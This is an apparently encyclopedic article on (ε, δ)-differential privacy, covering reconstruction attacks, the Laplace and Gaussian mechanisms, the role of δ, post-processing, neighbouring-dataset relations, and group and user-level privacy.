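# (ε, δ)-differential privacy and the privacy loss random variable

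## Datasets, mechanisms and the attacks that led to the definition

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised analysis can depend on any one person's data. Organisations use it to publish statistics from confidential records, most prominently in the 2020 US census. Two numbers express the strength of the guarantee. ε (epsilon) bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability before and after a change to one person's data, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is the amount of probability, normally tiny, by which the analysis may exceed that bound. Both numbers derive from the privacy loss random variable, which measures how strongly the observed output is evidence for one version of the data over another.

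### The data holder and the attacker

A trusted data holder, such as a hospital or a census office, keeps a dataset x with records about many people. The holder runs a mechanism M, a randomised procedure that takes x as input, and publishes its output. An attacker sees the output and tries to learn something about one person in the dataset.

Under older methods of anonymising data, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges, people assessed privacy by examining the released table. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that produced the table. Inspecting a published figure of 418 cannot show whether it was released with differential privacy, because that depends on which other figures the mechanism could have produced, and with what probabilities.

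*Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data* (Charest and Drechsler, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the whole dataset apart from one individual's data. Few real attackers know that much, but a data holder cannot find out what colleagues and relatives already know or what other databases contain. Assuming the worst avoids having to guess, and a risk estimate that rests on such a guess can fail as soon as somebody publishes a new source.

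An attacker who knows everything except one person's data only has to decide between versions of the dataset that differ in that person's data. Two such datasets, x and x′, are called *neighbours*. This is a working definition, as the relation has several variants that do not all protect the same thing.

### Comparing two counts

An employer that pays for its staff's health insurance may receive summary figures, such as the number of employees in treatment for cancer. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses this example to show how totals that look harmless can reveal private information. Suppose the count is 417 the day before a new employee joins and 418 the day after. If nothing else changed, the employer now knows that the new employee has cancer. Learning about one person by comparing two totals in this way is called a differencing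 attack. Other changes on the same day would make the conclusion less certain, but an attacker who knows about everyone else can subtract those changes.

Hiding names does not help here, because the figures contain none. Suppressing small numbers does not help either, because a rule that replaces every count under five with "less than 5" would leave both 417 and 418 unchanged. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a lecture chapter that grew out of a course by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, uses these figures for that reason. The employer does not need to ask a specially designed question, since any system that reports a running total produces such pairs of numbers.

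### Rebuilding a dataset from its statistics

Differencing extracts one secret from two numbers. A statistical agency publishes far more, and each one rules out some of the datasets that could have produced the tables. *What is Aggregate?* gives a toy census block with three male residents, whose median age is 30 and whose mean age is 34. If the highest possible age is 122, there are 317,750 possible combinations of three ages without the statistics. The median reduces them to 2,883. The mean fixes the sum of the ages at 102, so the youngest age determines the oldest, and 31 combinations remain. If the table also showed that two of the three are Black and that their mean age is 28, the ages could only be 26, 30 and 46.

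Those statistics are exact, and an obvious defence is to add error to them. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is needed. In their model, the dataset contains one secret bit for each of n people, say 1 for "in treatment" and 0 for "not in treatment". The attacker knows everything else about these people and asks counting questions such as "how many people in this group have a 1?" The attacker can define the group by known attributes such as age and postcode, so no question needs to name anyone. The data holder answers every question with an error of at most αn, for some fraction α. With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, each answer is within 50 of the true count.

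Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then takes as the guess any list of n bits that agrees with all the answers to within αn. At least one such list exists, since the true one qualifies. Dinur and Nissim proved that every such list is wrong about at most 4αn people. With α = 0.05, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the secrets, while blind guessing would recover about half.

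*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the proof, which is short. Suppose a guess is wrong about more than 4αn people. Each mistake is either a 0 that should be a 1 or a 1 that should be a 0, so at least one kind affects more than 2αn people. Suppose it is the 0s that should be 1s. The attacker has asked about every group, including the group made up of exactly these people. The true count in that group is above 2αn, but under the guess it is zero. The holder's answer is within αn of the true count, so it is more than αn from zero and the guess fails the test. The same argument works for the other kind of mistake.

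For 1,000 people, 2ⁿ has 302 digits, so this attack is only a proof of principle. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that needs only a constant multiple of n questions, about groups that the attacker picks at random. The attacker lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard and fast optimisation method) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. The attack gets at most on the order of (αn)² people wrong, where αn is the error in the answers, so it succeeds when the error is well below √n. For a million people √n is 1,000, so the attack needs answers accurate to well within 0.1% of the population.

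An error of √n is roughly what you get by estimating a count from a random half of the dataset. A data holder who answers enough questions more accurately than that reveals the dataset. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim concluded that unless the number of questions grows more slowly than the dataset, the noise needed to prevent a breach leaves the database almost useless. They also noted that in a very large database, a number of questions much smaller than n can still be plenty.

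For years the result was mostly theoretical. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested reconstruction on data from a whole country. The US Census Bureau had protected the 2010 census by swapping some households' records between places before publishing more than 150 billion totals in 180 sets of tables. From 34 of those sets, Abowd and colleagues rebuilt individual records containing census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, every rebuilt record matched the confidential file behind the tables, with ages grouped into 38 bins. In those blocks, an attacker could then infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common answer on their block, with 95% accuracy.

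Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed an earlier version of the Bureau's account, in which its researchers said they could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each attaches different identities to the records. This is a good objection where several reconstructions fit, but it hardly applies to the 97 million, because Abowd and colleagues counted only blocks in which an attacker can verify, from the published tables alone, that the reconstruction is exact.

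Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. The textbook name for this general pattern is the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. A data holder who wants to keep answering many questions must make the answers less accurate by adding noise, but preventing reconstruction is not a sufficient standard for choosing how much. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a holder who secretly picks a random half of the dataset and answers every question from that half. No attacker can rebuild the whole dataset, because half of the secrets never influence an answer, but the people in the chosen half have no protection.

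### Adding noise to a count

Randomised response is a survey technique that adds noise before the data reach the holder. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully; on tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Each answer is therefore true with probability 3/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so it is some evidence of the true answer but far from proof.

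An analyst who knows the procedure can still estimate the count. If 200 of 1,000 people would truthfully say yes, the expected number of yeses is 350, with 150 from those 200 people and 200 from the other 800. The analyst subtracts 250 (a quarter of the respondents) and doubles the remaining 100 to get 200. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 27, which grows with the square root of the number of respondents.

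A trusted holder can publish a much more accurate count by computing it exactly and then adding noise once. The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the statistic, written Δ, the most that the statistic can change between neighbouring datasets. A count has sensitivity 1, because one person can change it by at most one. For the mean of n values that all lie between a and b, with n public, the sensitivity is (b − a)/n. If the values are unbounded, so is the sensitivity, and no finite amount of noise is enough; a holder who wants to publish mean income has to cap the incomes first. Sensitivity is a worst case over all pairs of neighbours, so it depends only on the statistic and reveals nothing about the actual data.

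The Laplace mechanism adds noise y drawn from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−|y|/b). The scale b is Δ/ε, which for a count is 1/ε. If the true count is 417, the density of the output at t is proportional to exp(−ε|t − 417|), and if the true count is 418, it is proportional to exp(−ε|t − 418|). The distances from t to 417 and 418 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε for every t.

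With ε = 0.5 that factor is 1.65, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, less than 1% of a count of 417. If the employer compares two noisy counts, each with fresh noise, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4, and the new employee's illness shifts the difference by 1. Any difference the employer sees is at most 1.65 times as likely if the new employee has cancer as if not, and vice versa. The noise stays the same size however large the firm is. Because the data holder is trusted with the true data, Laplace noise at the factor of 3 that randomised response gives has a standard deviation of only 1.3, compared with 27 for randomised response in the survey of 1,000 people.

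Sensitivity and ε both date from 2006, when Dwork, McSherry, Adam Smith and Kobbi Nissim, who had worked on the reconstruction attack, proved in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* that this recipe works for any statistic of finite sensitivity. They called the property "ε-indistinguishability". Cryptographers normally want leakage to be negligible, but the paper explains why a useful output cannot meet that standard here. Changing one person's data at a time can turn any dataset into any other in at most n steps. If ε were far smaller than 1/n, even all n steps together would barely affect the output, so it would be useless for learning about the data.

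The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution. This distribution has thinner tails than the Laplace distribution, so the ratio between the output's densities under 417 and under 418 grows without limit as the output falls further out, and no ε covers every output. However, outputs far enough out to break a given bound are very rare, and in the same year *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi, McSherry, Ilya Mironov and Moni Naor, 2006) introduced δ to allow for them. The paper showed that for a count, with ε no larger than 1, a variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough.

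At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a variance of 116 and a standard deviation of about 10.8. The ratio of densities then exceeds 1.65 only when the noise is more than about 57 in the wrong direction. That is over five standard deviations out and has a probability well below one in a million. For a single count at this δ, Laplace noise is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 2.8 rather than 10.8, although *Our Data, Ourselves* describes Gaussian noise as somewhat more accurate at the same ε. Gaussian noise becomes attractive when a data holder publishes many statistics from the same data, because a small δ then permits a much tighter bound on the total leakage than adding up the worst cases.

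## The (ε, δ) inequality

Laplace noise never breaks the e^ε bound, and Gaussian noise breaks it only at very rare outputs. One inequality covers both mechanisms. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here Pr[M(x) ∈ S] is the probability that the output falls in S when the holder runs M on x. This probability can be at most e^ε times the corresponding probability for x′, plus δ. If ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, an event with probability 10% under x′ has probability at most about 16.5% under x. Researchers call the guarantee *pure* differential privacy if δ = 0 and *approximate* differential privacy if δ > 0.

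The factor could also have been 1 + ε, which is almost the same as e^ε when ε is small (e^0.1 is about 1.105). Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, explains that e^ε is more convenient because multiplying such factors adds their exponents, so e^0.1 times e^0.2 is e^0.3.

### What the inequality has to hold for

The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets the holder has never had. Establishing the guarantee therefore requires a proof about the mechanism M, and running M on the real data is not enough, however many times it is done.

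"Every pair" includes both orders, since if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. Checking only one order could miss a mechanism that exposes ill people half the time. Suppose a mechanism prints "ill" with probability 1/2 if a certain person is ill, and otherwise prints nothing. If the person is healthy, it always prints nothing. With the healthy dataset on the left of the inequality, the mechanism passes with δ = 0 and e^ε = 2, because "nothing" has probability 1 on the left and 1/2 on the right. With the ill dataset on the left, "ill" has probability 1/2 on the left and 0 on the right, so no ε satisfies the inequality with δ = 0.

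As Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the probabilities come only from M's random choices, which the data holder controls. The datasets are fixed, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how typical the data are or what the attacker believes. Because an exact count uses no randomness, it cannot be differentially private in any useful sense. If the true count is 418, the output is 418 with probability 1, but a neighbouring dataset with a count of 417 produces that output with probability 0, so the inequality fails for every δ below 1.

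### Two mechanisms with δ = 0

For pure differential privacy, it is enough to check single outputs. If each output is at most e^ε times as likely under x as under x′, adding up the probabilities of the outputs in S gives the same bound for S.

In randomised response, which Warner published in 1965, each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4. Suppose datasets x and x′ differ only in the twelfth respondent's true answer. The respondents randomise their answers independently, so the probability of any full list of answers is a product with one factor per person. In the ratio of this probability under x to that under x′, every factor except the twelfth cancels. The twelfth factor is 3/4 for one dataset and 1/4 for the other, so the ratio is either 3 or 1/3. Randomised response therefore satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

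For a smaller ε, respondents have to lie more often. They tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1. In a survey of 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the estimated count then rises from 27 to about 316, which makes the survey nearly worthless. Laplace noise at the same ε has a standard deviation of 14.

With Laplace noise the output is continuous, so the check uses densities. These differ by at most a factor of e^ε, and integrating them over S gives the same bound for the probability of S. At ε = 0.5, the probability of publishing 420 or more is 18.4% if the true count is 418 and 11.2% if it is 417, a ratio of exactly e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probability of an output between 417 and 418 is 19.7% in both cases, so an attacker who learns only that the output fell in this range learns nothing about which count is true.

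The ratio stays at 1.65 for both "500 or more" and "5,000 or more", although the second practically never happens. A more standard measure, *statistical difference* (also called total variation distance), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two datasets give to any one event. For a rare event, that difference is negligible whatever the ratio. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) contrasts this with the multiplicative comparison, which requires even very unlikely events to have approximately the same probability under both datasets.

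### Why δ is there

This strictness about rare events is also the weakness of pure differential privacy, because it rules out Gaussian noise at δ = 0 however much the holder adds. With variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio between the densities of an output t under 418 and under 417 is (t − 417.5)/σ². A larger σ² makes this line less steep, but the logarithm still exceeds any fixed ε when t is large enough.

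Some mechanisms have outputs that are possible under only one of the two datasets. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, give binomial noise as an example. Suppose a data holder tosses 20 coins and adds the number of heads, minus 10, to the count. The output lies between 407 and 427 if the true count is 417, and between 408 and 428 if it is 418. An output of 428 therefore proves that the count is 418. This output occurs only if all 20 coins land heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, but with δ = 0 it rules out every finite ε. With δ > 0 the inequality can hold, provided that δ is at least that probability. Binomial noise is useful in practice because several parties can each toss some of the coins and add up the results, so no single party has to generate all the noise.

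In both examples, the analysis depends entirely on outputs that nobody is likely ever to see. Steinke gives this as the reason for moving to weaker definitions. According to *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015), several results show that even a negligible δ brings substantial improvements over pure differential privacy.

δ depends only on the output probabilities of M, so external events such as a stolen laptop or a careless employee do not affect it. People often misinterpret δ, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes. For example, *Differential Privacy* (2022), an introduction to the subject, incorrectly describes it as the probability that factors external to the mechanism break the guarantee. "The probability that the ε bound fails" is much closer, though still not exact.

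### Why single outputs are not enough

Once δ is positive, checking the inequality one output at a time no longer works. Vadhan's example is a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset together with a random number. If δ = 10⁻⁶ and the number is drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000, each possible output (the dataset plus one particular number) has probability 10⁻⁶, which is no more than δ. The inequality therefore holds for every single output, even if that output is impossible under x′, although the mechanism always publishes everyone's data.

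To see the problem, let S be the set of all million outputs that show the dataset x. The output always falls in S under x and never under x′, so the inequality for S requires δ = 1. Adding up the million single-output inequalities does not prove the inequality for S with a smaller δ, because their δ terms add up to 1. When δ = 0, the terms add up to 0, so checking single outputs is enough for pure differential privacy.

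### Setting ε to zero

If ε and δ are both zero, M has the same output distribution on any two neighbours, and hence on any two datasets of the same size, so its output carries no information about the data.

When ε = 0 and δ is positive, the inequality limits the statistical difference between M(x) and M(x′) to δ, so δ alone bounds how much one person can change the probability of any event. Vadhan shows that no value of δ makes this a workable definition of privacy, although it looks simpler than the full one.

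When ε = 0, a δ far below 1/n makes the output useless for the same reason that an ε far below 1/n does. Changing all n people's data, one person at a time, shifts the probability of any event by at most nδ. Suppose a health survey of a million people publishes a figure for the number who are ill, with δ = 10⁻⁹, so that nδ = 0.001. The probability that the figure is above 500,000 can then differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point between a population in which everybody is ill and one in which nobody is.

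A larger δ allows useful outputs, but also serious privacy violations. In a dataset of n records, if δ is at least 1/(2n), a mechanism may toss a fair coin and, on heads, publish the complete record of one person picked uniformly at random. Each person's record is then published with probability 1/(2n), so changing one record changes the probability of any event by at most that amount. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition, even though it publishes someone's complete record half the time.

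A positive ε avoids this dilemma because the factors e^ε multiply over successive one-person changes. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, their product is e^100, so outputs from very different datasets can look very different. Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε, δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, give a formula for the most that a single change can shift the probability of an event. They study mechanisms that each person runs on their own record, but the formula holds for any two distributions that satisfy the inequality in both orders. The maximum shift is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which equals δ when ε = 0 and is about 24.5 percentage points when ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

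With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the inequality lets a mechanism publish a person's record with probability at most 10⁻⁶. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the record cannot appear in the output if it is not in the data, so its probability under x′ is zero and the bound is e^ε · 0 + δ = δ. A definition that only limited shifts in probability to 24.5 percentage points would let the mechanism publish each record with probability 24.5%. Under the (ε, δ) inequality, large shifts are possible only for events that are already fairly likely without the person's data. This is why ε and δ can have very different sizes. Steinke suggests an ε of around 1 and a δ of at most 10⁻⁶ as examples.

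### How small δ should be

Even with δ = 10⁻⁶, the definition allows some bad mechanisms. One example publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which the mechanism leaves unpublished with probability 1 − δ. The rest of the output has the same distribution for both datasets, so the probability of any event differs by at most δ, and the mechanism satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy. It also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε > 0, since a larger ε only loosens the inequality.

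With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁶, the mechanism publishes one record on average. The probability that it publishes at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The table gives this probability for other dataset sizes, the largest of which is roughly the population of the United States.

| Number of records | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻⁹ | δ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
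| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 330 million | practically 100% | 28% | 0.03% |

The expected number of exposed people is nδ. The usual rule is to choose δ far below 1/n, which keeps this number far below one. A δ that is adequate for a survey of 1,000 people can be much too large for a census.

Theorists often want δ to shrink faster than any power of 1/n. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* uses 1/n^(log n), which for a million people is about 10⁻⁸³ if the logarithm is natural. Such small values are less demanding than they look, because the required noise grows very slowly as δ falls. By the formula from *Our Data, Ourselves*, reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise needed on a count at ε = 0.5 from 10.8 to 15.1, an increase of about 40%.

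Even when δ is far below 1/n, a mechanism can expose the whole dataset. A mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, is also (0, δ)-differentially private. Vadhan therefore treats δ as a bound on the probability of a catastrophe like this, and wants it to be as small as the failure probabilities that cryptographers accept.

Dwork and Roth discuss the view that a method is good enough if it compromises "just a few" participants. They grant that this view has some merit, since society may weigh the harm against the benefits, but object that the few may be outliers, for whom privacy can matter most. For a single dataset, publishing a small random sample of complete records is one way to act on this view. Differential privacy is meant for those who reject it, but when δ is several times 1/n, the definition no longer rules out such a release.

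Canonne (2021) replies in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* that the definition allows these catastrophes, but the algorithms people actually use do not cause them. For example, if a count is released with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10.8 and ε = 0.5, the ratio of densities exceeds the bound of 1.65 with a probability of about one in 20 million. It exceeds 2.72 only if the noise is more than ten standard deviations from zero, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁶. When the ratio exceeds the bound, the excess is almost always small, and the output is still only a noisy number.

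The reply is convincing for Gaussian noise, but it relies on knowing the mechanism. Someone who knows only that a system satisfies (0.5, 10⁻⁶)-differential privacy cannot tell whether it adds Gaussian noise or occasionally publishes a medical file. Binomial noise is an intermediate case, since its most extreme outputs reveal the true count with certainty. With Gaussian noise, a smaller δ reduces accuracy only slightly, so there is rarely a good reason to ignore the rule.

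### Post-processing

If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any computation that does not access the data again, then f(M(x)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. The guarantee therefore still holds if a statistician rounds the published output, or if an attacker combines it with a leaked customer database and spends a year of computing time on the result.

The proof relies on the fact that the inequality holds for every set of outputs. Let T be any set of final results, and let S be the set of all outputs y for which f(y) is in T. The final result is in T exactly when the output of M is in S, so

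Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ T] + δ.

If f is randomized, we can treat its random choices as made in advance. For each outcome of those choices, f is a deterministic function, so the inequality holds with the same ε and δ. It then also holds on average over the outcomes.

This argument makes no assumptions about the attacker's skill, computing power or other sources of information. For example, T could be the event that an insurer raises a particular person's premium after studying the published figures. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, if the probability of a raise is 2% with one version of the person's data, it is at most about 3.3% with any other.

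Data holders benefit too. Laplace noise can turn a count of 2 into −1.7, and the holder can replace every negative number with zero and round the rest without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, regards post-processing as so basic that any definition of differential privacy must satisfy it. This requirement rules out the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, because an analyst can double the distance by doubling every output, without learning anything. It also rules out the version of the inequality applied only to single outputs. The mechanism that publishes the dataset with a random number satisfies that version, but no longer does once someone deletes the number.

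The condition that f does not use the data again is easy to break by accident. Suppose a data holder wants to avoid large errors and reruns the Laplace mechanism until the noisy count is within 5 of the true one. Each run is private on its own, but deciding whether to rerun requires the true count. If that count is 417, the published number lies between 412 and 422, and if it is 418, between 413 and 423. Publishing 422.5 would therefore rule out 417, which violates the pure guarantee. If an analyst reads one noisy count and then asks the holder for another, that is not post-processing either, because the second answer uses the data again and adds to the total leakage.

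## Which datasets count as neighbours

An (ε, δ) guarantee has no definite meaning until the data holder states which datasets are neighbours. The holder must decide what kind of change turns a dataset into its neighbour and how much data one change may affect. The kind of change is easiest to explain when each person has exactly one record.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes three common neighbour relations. Add-or-remove is also called "unbounded" differential privacy, and replacement is also called "bounded", "edit" or "substitute".

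| Relation | How x′ differs from x | What the guarantee mainly hides | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove | It has one record more or one fewer | Whether a person is in the dataset | Secret |
| Replace | One record has different contents | What a person's record contains | Public |
| Zero-out | A null record stands in place of one record | Whether a person's slot holds any data | Number of slots public, number of real records secret |

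A guarantee that treats a dataset's size as public may not stop a differencing attack. Suppose an insurer keeps a separate file of employees in treatment for cancer and publishes the exact number of records in it. Under replacement, every neighbour of a file with 418 records also has 418 records, so publishing the size satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But if the employer sees the count rise from 417 to 418, it can still identify the new patient. Under add-or-remove, publishing the exact size, like any other exact count, does not satisfy the definition.

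If the file instead covers all employees and has a column for cancer treatment, the number of patients is a sum over that column, so replacement does protect it. Replacement therefore suits datasets whose membership is not secret, such as a census that is supposed to include everyone.

The neighbour relation also affects the sensitivity of a statistic. If each record contributes a number between 0 and 1 to a sum, adding, removing or replacing a record changes the sum by at most 1. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, adding or removing a record still changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. Zero-out gives a sensitivity of 1 in both cases, because a null record contributes nothing.

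Laplace noise of scale 2 therefore gives ε = 0.5 for the sum of numbers between 0 and 1 under any of these relations. For numbers between −1 and 1, the same noise gives ε = 0.5 under add-or-remove and ε = 1 under replacement. Replacement can also need less noise. With ages between 18 and 90, adding a record can change the sum by 90, while replacing one changes it by at most 72.

Averages are harder to publish accurately under add-or-remove, because the number of records, n, is secret. With 1,000 values between 0 and 1 and a public n, Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 gives the mean an error with a standard deviation of about 0.003. If n is secret, the data holder can publish a noisy sum and a noisy count, each with ε = 0.25, and divide the sum by the count. For a mean near 0.5, the error then has a standard deviation of about 0.006.

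### Converting one guarantee into another

A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition. Let x° be the dataset in between, without the old record or the new one. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private under add-or-remove, applying the inequality twice gives

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x°) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

M is therefore (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differentially private under replacement. For example, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ become ε = 1 and δ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The conversion works for every mechanism, so it can overstate the privacy loss of a particular one. With Laplace noise, ε doubles for the sum of numbers between −1 and 1 but stays the same for numbers between 0 and 1.

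A guarantee under replacement carries over to add-or-remove with the same ε and δ if the mechanism accepts null records, as Steinke points out. A record can then be removed by replacing it with a null, which the mechanism ignores. Without null records the conversion can fail completely. For example, releasing the exact number of records has a perfect guarantee under replacement but none under add-or-remove. Once nulls are allowed, a program that reports the number of real records loses its guarantee under replacement too, because replacing a real record with a null changes the number.

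Steinke says that work on differential privacy often glosses over the choice of neighbouring relation. The choice can change ε by a factor of two, which hardly matters for many purposes, but it does affect the precise analysis of mechanisms that work on random samples of the records.

### Attacks on the contents of a record

The factor of two matters in practice for machine learning. The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the program takes a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model to fit that record better. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

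Adding or removing a record changes this sum by a vector of length at most C. Replacing a record can change it by a vector of length 2C if the old and new gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions. This is the many-dimensional version of replacing −1 with 1.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) built attacks around this worst case, in which the attacker knows that the training data contained one of two records and must work out which. They calculated a lower bound on the true ε from the attacker's error rates over many training runs. On datasets designed to make the attack as easy as possible, with 25,000 runs per estimate, this bound was above the ε calculated for add-or-remove and close to the ε calculated for replacement. The calculation for replacement used the details of DP-SGD and gave a smaller ε than the general conversion.

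Pradhan and colleagues also ran the test on more realistic data. They retrained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, training 2,500 models per estimate, half with each of the two records. The measured ε again exceeded the add-or-remove bound. The attack worked best when the attacker could set the gradients directly and when each batch contained a large share of the data. Attackers who could only choose the record did worse, and their measured ε stayed within the add-or-remove bound when the model was trained from scratch on shopping data.

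These results are consistent with the add-or-remove guarantee, which allows an ε up to twice as large for replacement. People may misread a reported ε, however, because most software libraries for private training calculate it for add-or-remove. A hospital that trains a model on patients whose participation is common knowledge, and wants to hide only their diagnoses, needs the ε for replacement.

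### Groups of records

The two-step argument extends to datasets that differ in k records. Moving from x to x′ one record at a time and applying the inequality at each step gives

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ.

The bracket is a geometric series with sum (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record is therefore also differentially private for any k records, with kε in place of ε and δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) in place of δ. This property is called *group privacy*.

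Suppose a family of ten takes part in a health survey with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For the whole family, ε is 5 and δ is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The factor e^ε rises from 1.65 to 148, so an event with a probability of 0.1% without the family's data could have a probability of about 15% with it. For a group of 27, the formula gives a δ above 1, so the inequality no longer limits the probability of any event.

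Some of this weakening is unavoidable. For a count with Laplace noise, ten people together can change the probability of an output by a factor of e^5. The general conversion overstates ε for Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10.8, which the earlier formula gives for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Ten people shift the count by 10, and at δ = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ the conversion gives ε = 5, while a direct calculation gives ε ≈ 3.3.

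For DP-SGD, the general conversion can fail to give a useful bound. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives the example of a training run with 2,000 steps in which each record has a 1% chance of entering each batch. For groups of nine or more, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε. To reach a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the group, it had to compute ε for a single record at a far smaller δ, and that calculation became numerically unstable. Ganesh's method avoids this step by working with the number of the group's records in each batch. Up to rounding, it gives the exact guarantee against an attacker who sees the model after every step.

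### The unit of privacy

The k records in a group often belong to one person. A hospital file may contain dozens of visits by one patient, and a phone company may hold thousands of location reports from one customer. Instead of relying on group privacy, the data holder can define neighbours by a larger *unit of privacy*. Neighbours differ in one entry when the unit is a record or an event, and in everything one person contributed when the unit is a user.

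User-level privacy and group privacy overlap but differ. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) explains that user-level privacy covers the records of one user, while group privacy covers any set of k records, including records from several people. A user-level guarantee, however, still holds for a user with more than k records.

Suppose a bus company publishes the total number of journeys in a 30-day month, counting at most four journeys per passenger per day. It adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, where neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one unit. The table shows what this guarantee means for three choices of unit, and how much protection remains for all the journeys of a passenger who makes the maximum of 120.

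| Unit of privacy | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise | ε for all 120 journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journey | 1 | 2.8 | 60 |
| One passenger's day | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| One passenger's month | 120 | 339 | 0.5 |

The company could truthfully advertise ε = 0.5 in every row. With one journey as the unit, an attacker may be unable to tell whether a passenger took the 8:15 bus on a particular Tuesday, but may still easily detect that the passenger commutes by bus. If passengers make a million journeys a month, an error of 339 hardly matters, and the company has little reason to choose a smaller unit.

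The loss of accuracy is greater when the company publishes detailed maps, because many cells contain only a few journeys. *PrivSTD* (Ye, Hu et al., 2026) notes that noise can overwhelm the data on fine grids, and that protecting a user's full trajectory makes this worse because the sensitivity is much higher. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma et al., 2025) reports that real deployments often use one user or one user's day as the unit of protection. Others protect a single action, or whether a user made a trip in a given week.

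Neighbouring graphs can be defined by edges or by nodes. In a graph of friendships, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. Edge neighbours differ in one friendship, while node neighbours differ in one person and all of that person's friendships. In a network of 1,000 people, the total number of friendships has sensitivity 1 under the edge definition and 999 under the node definition. An edge-level guarantee with ε = 0.5 protects the whole friend list of someone with 40 friends only at ε = 20.

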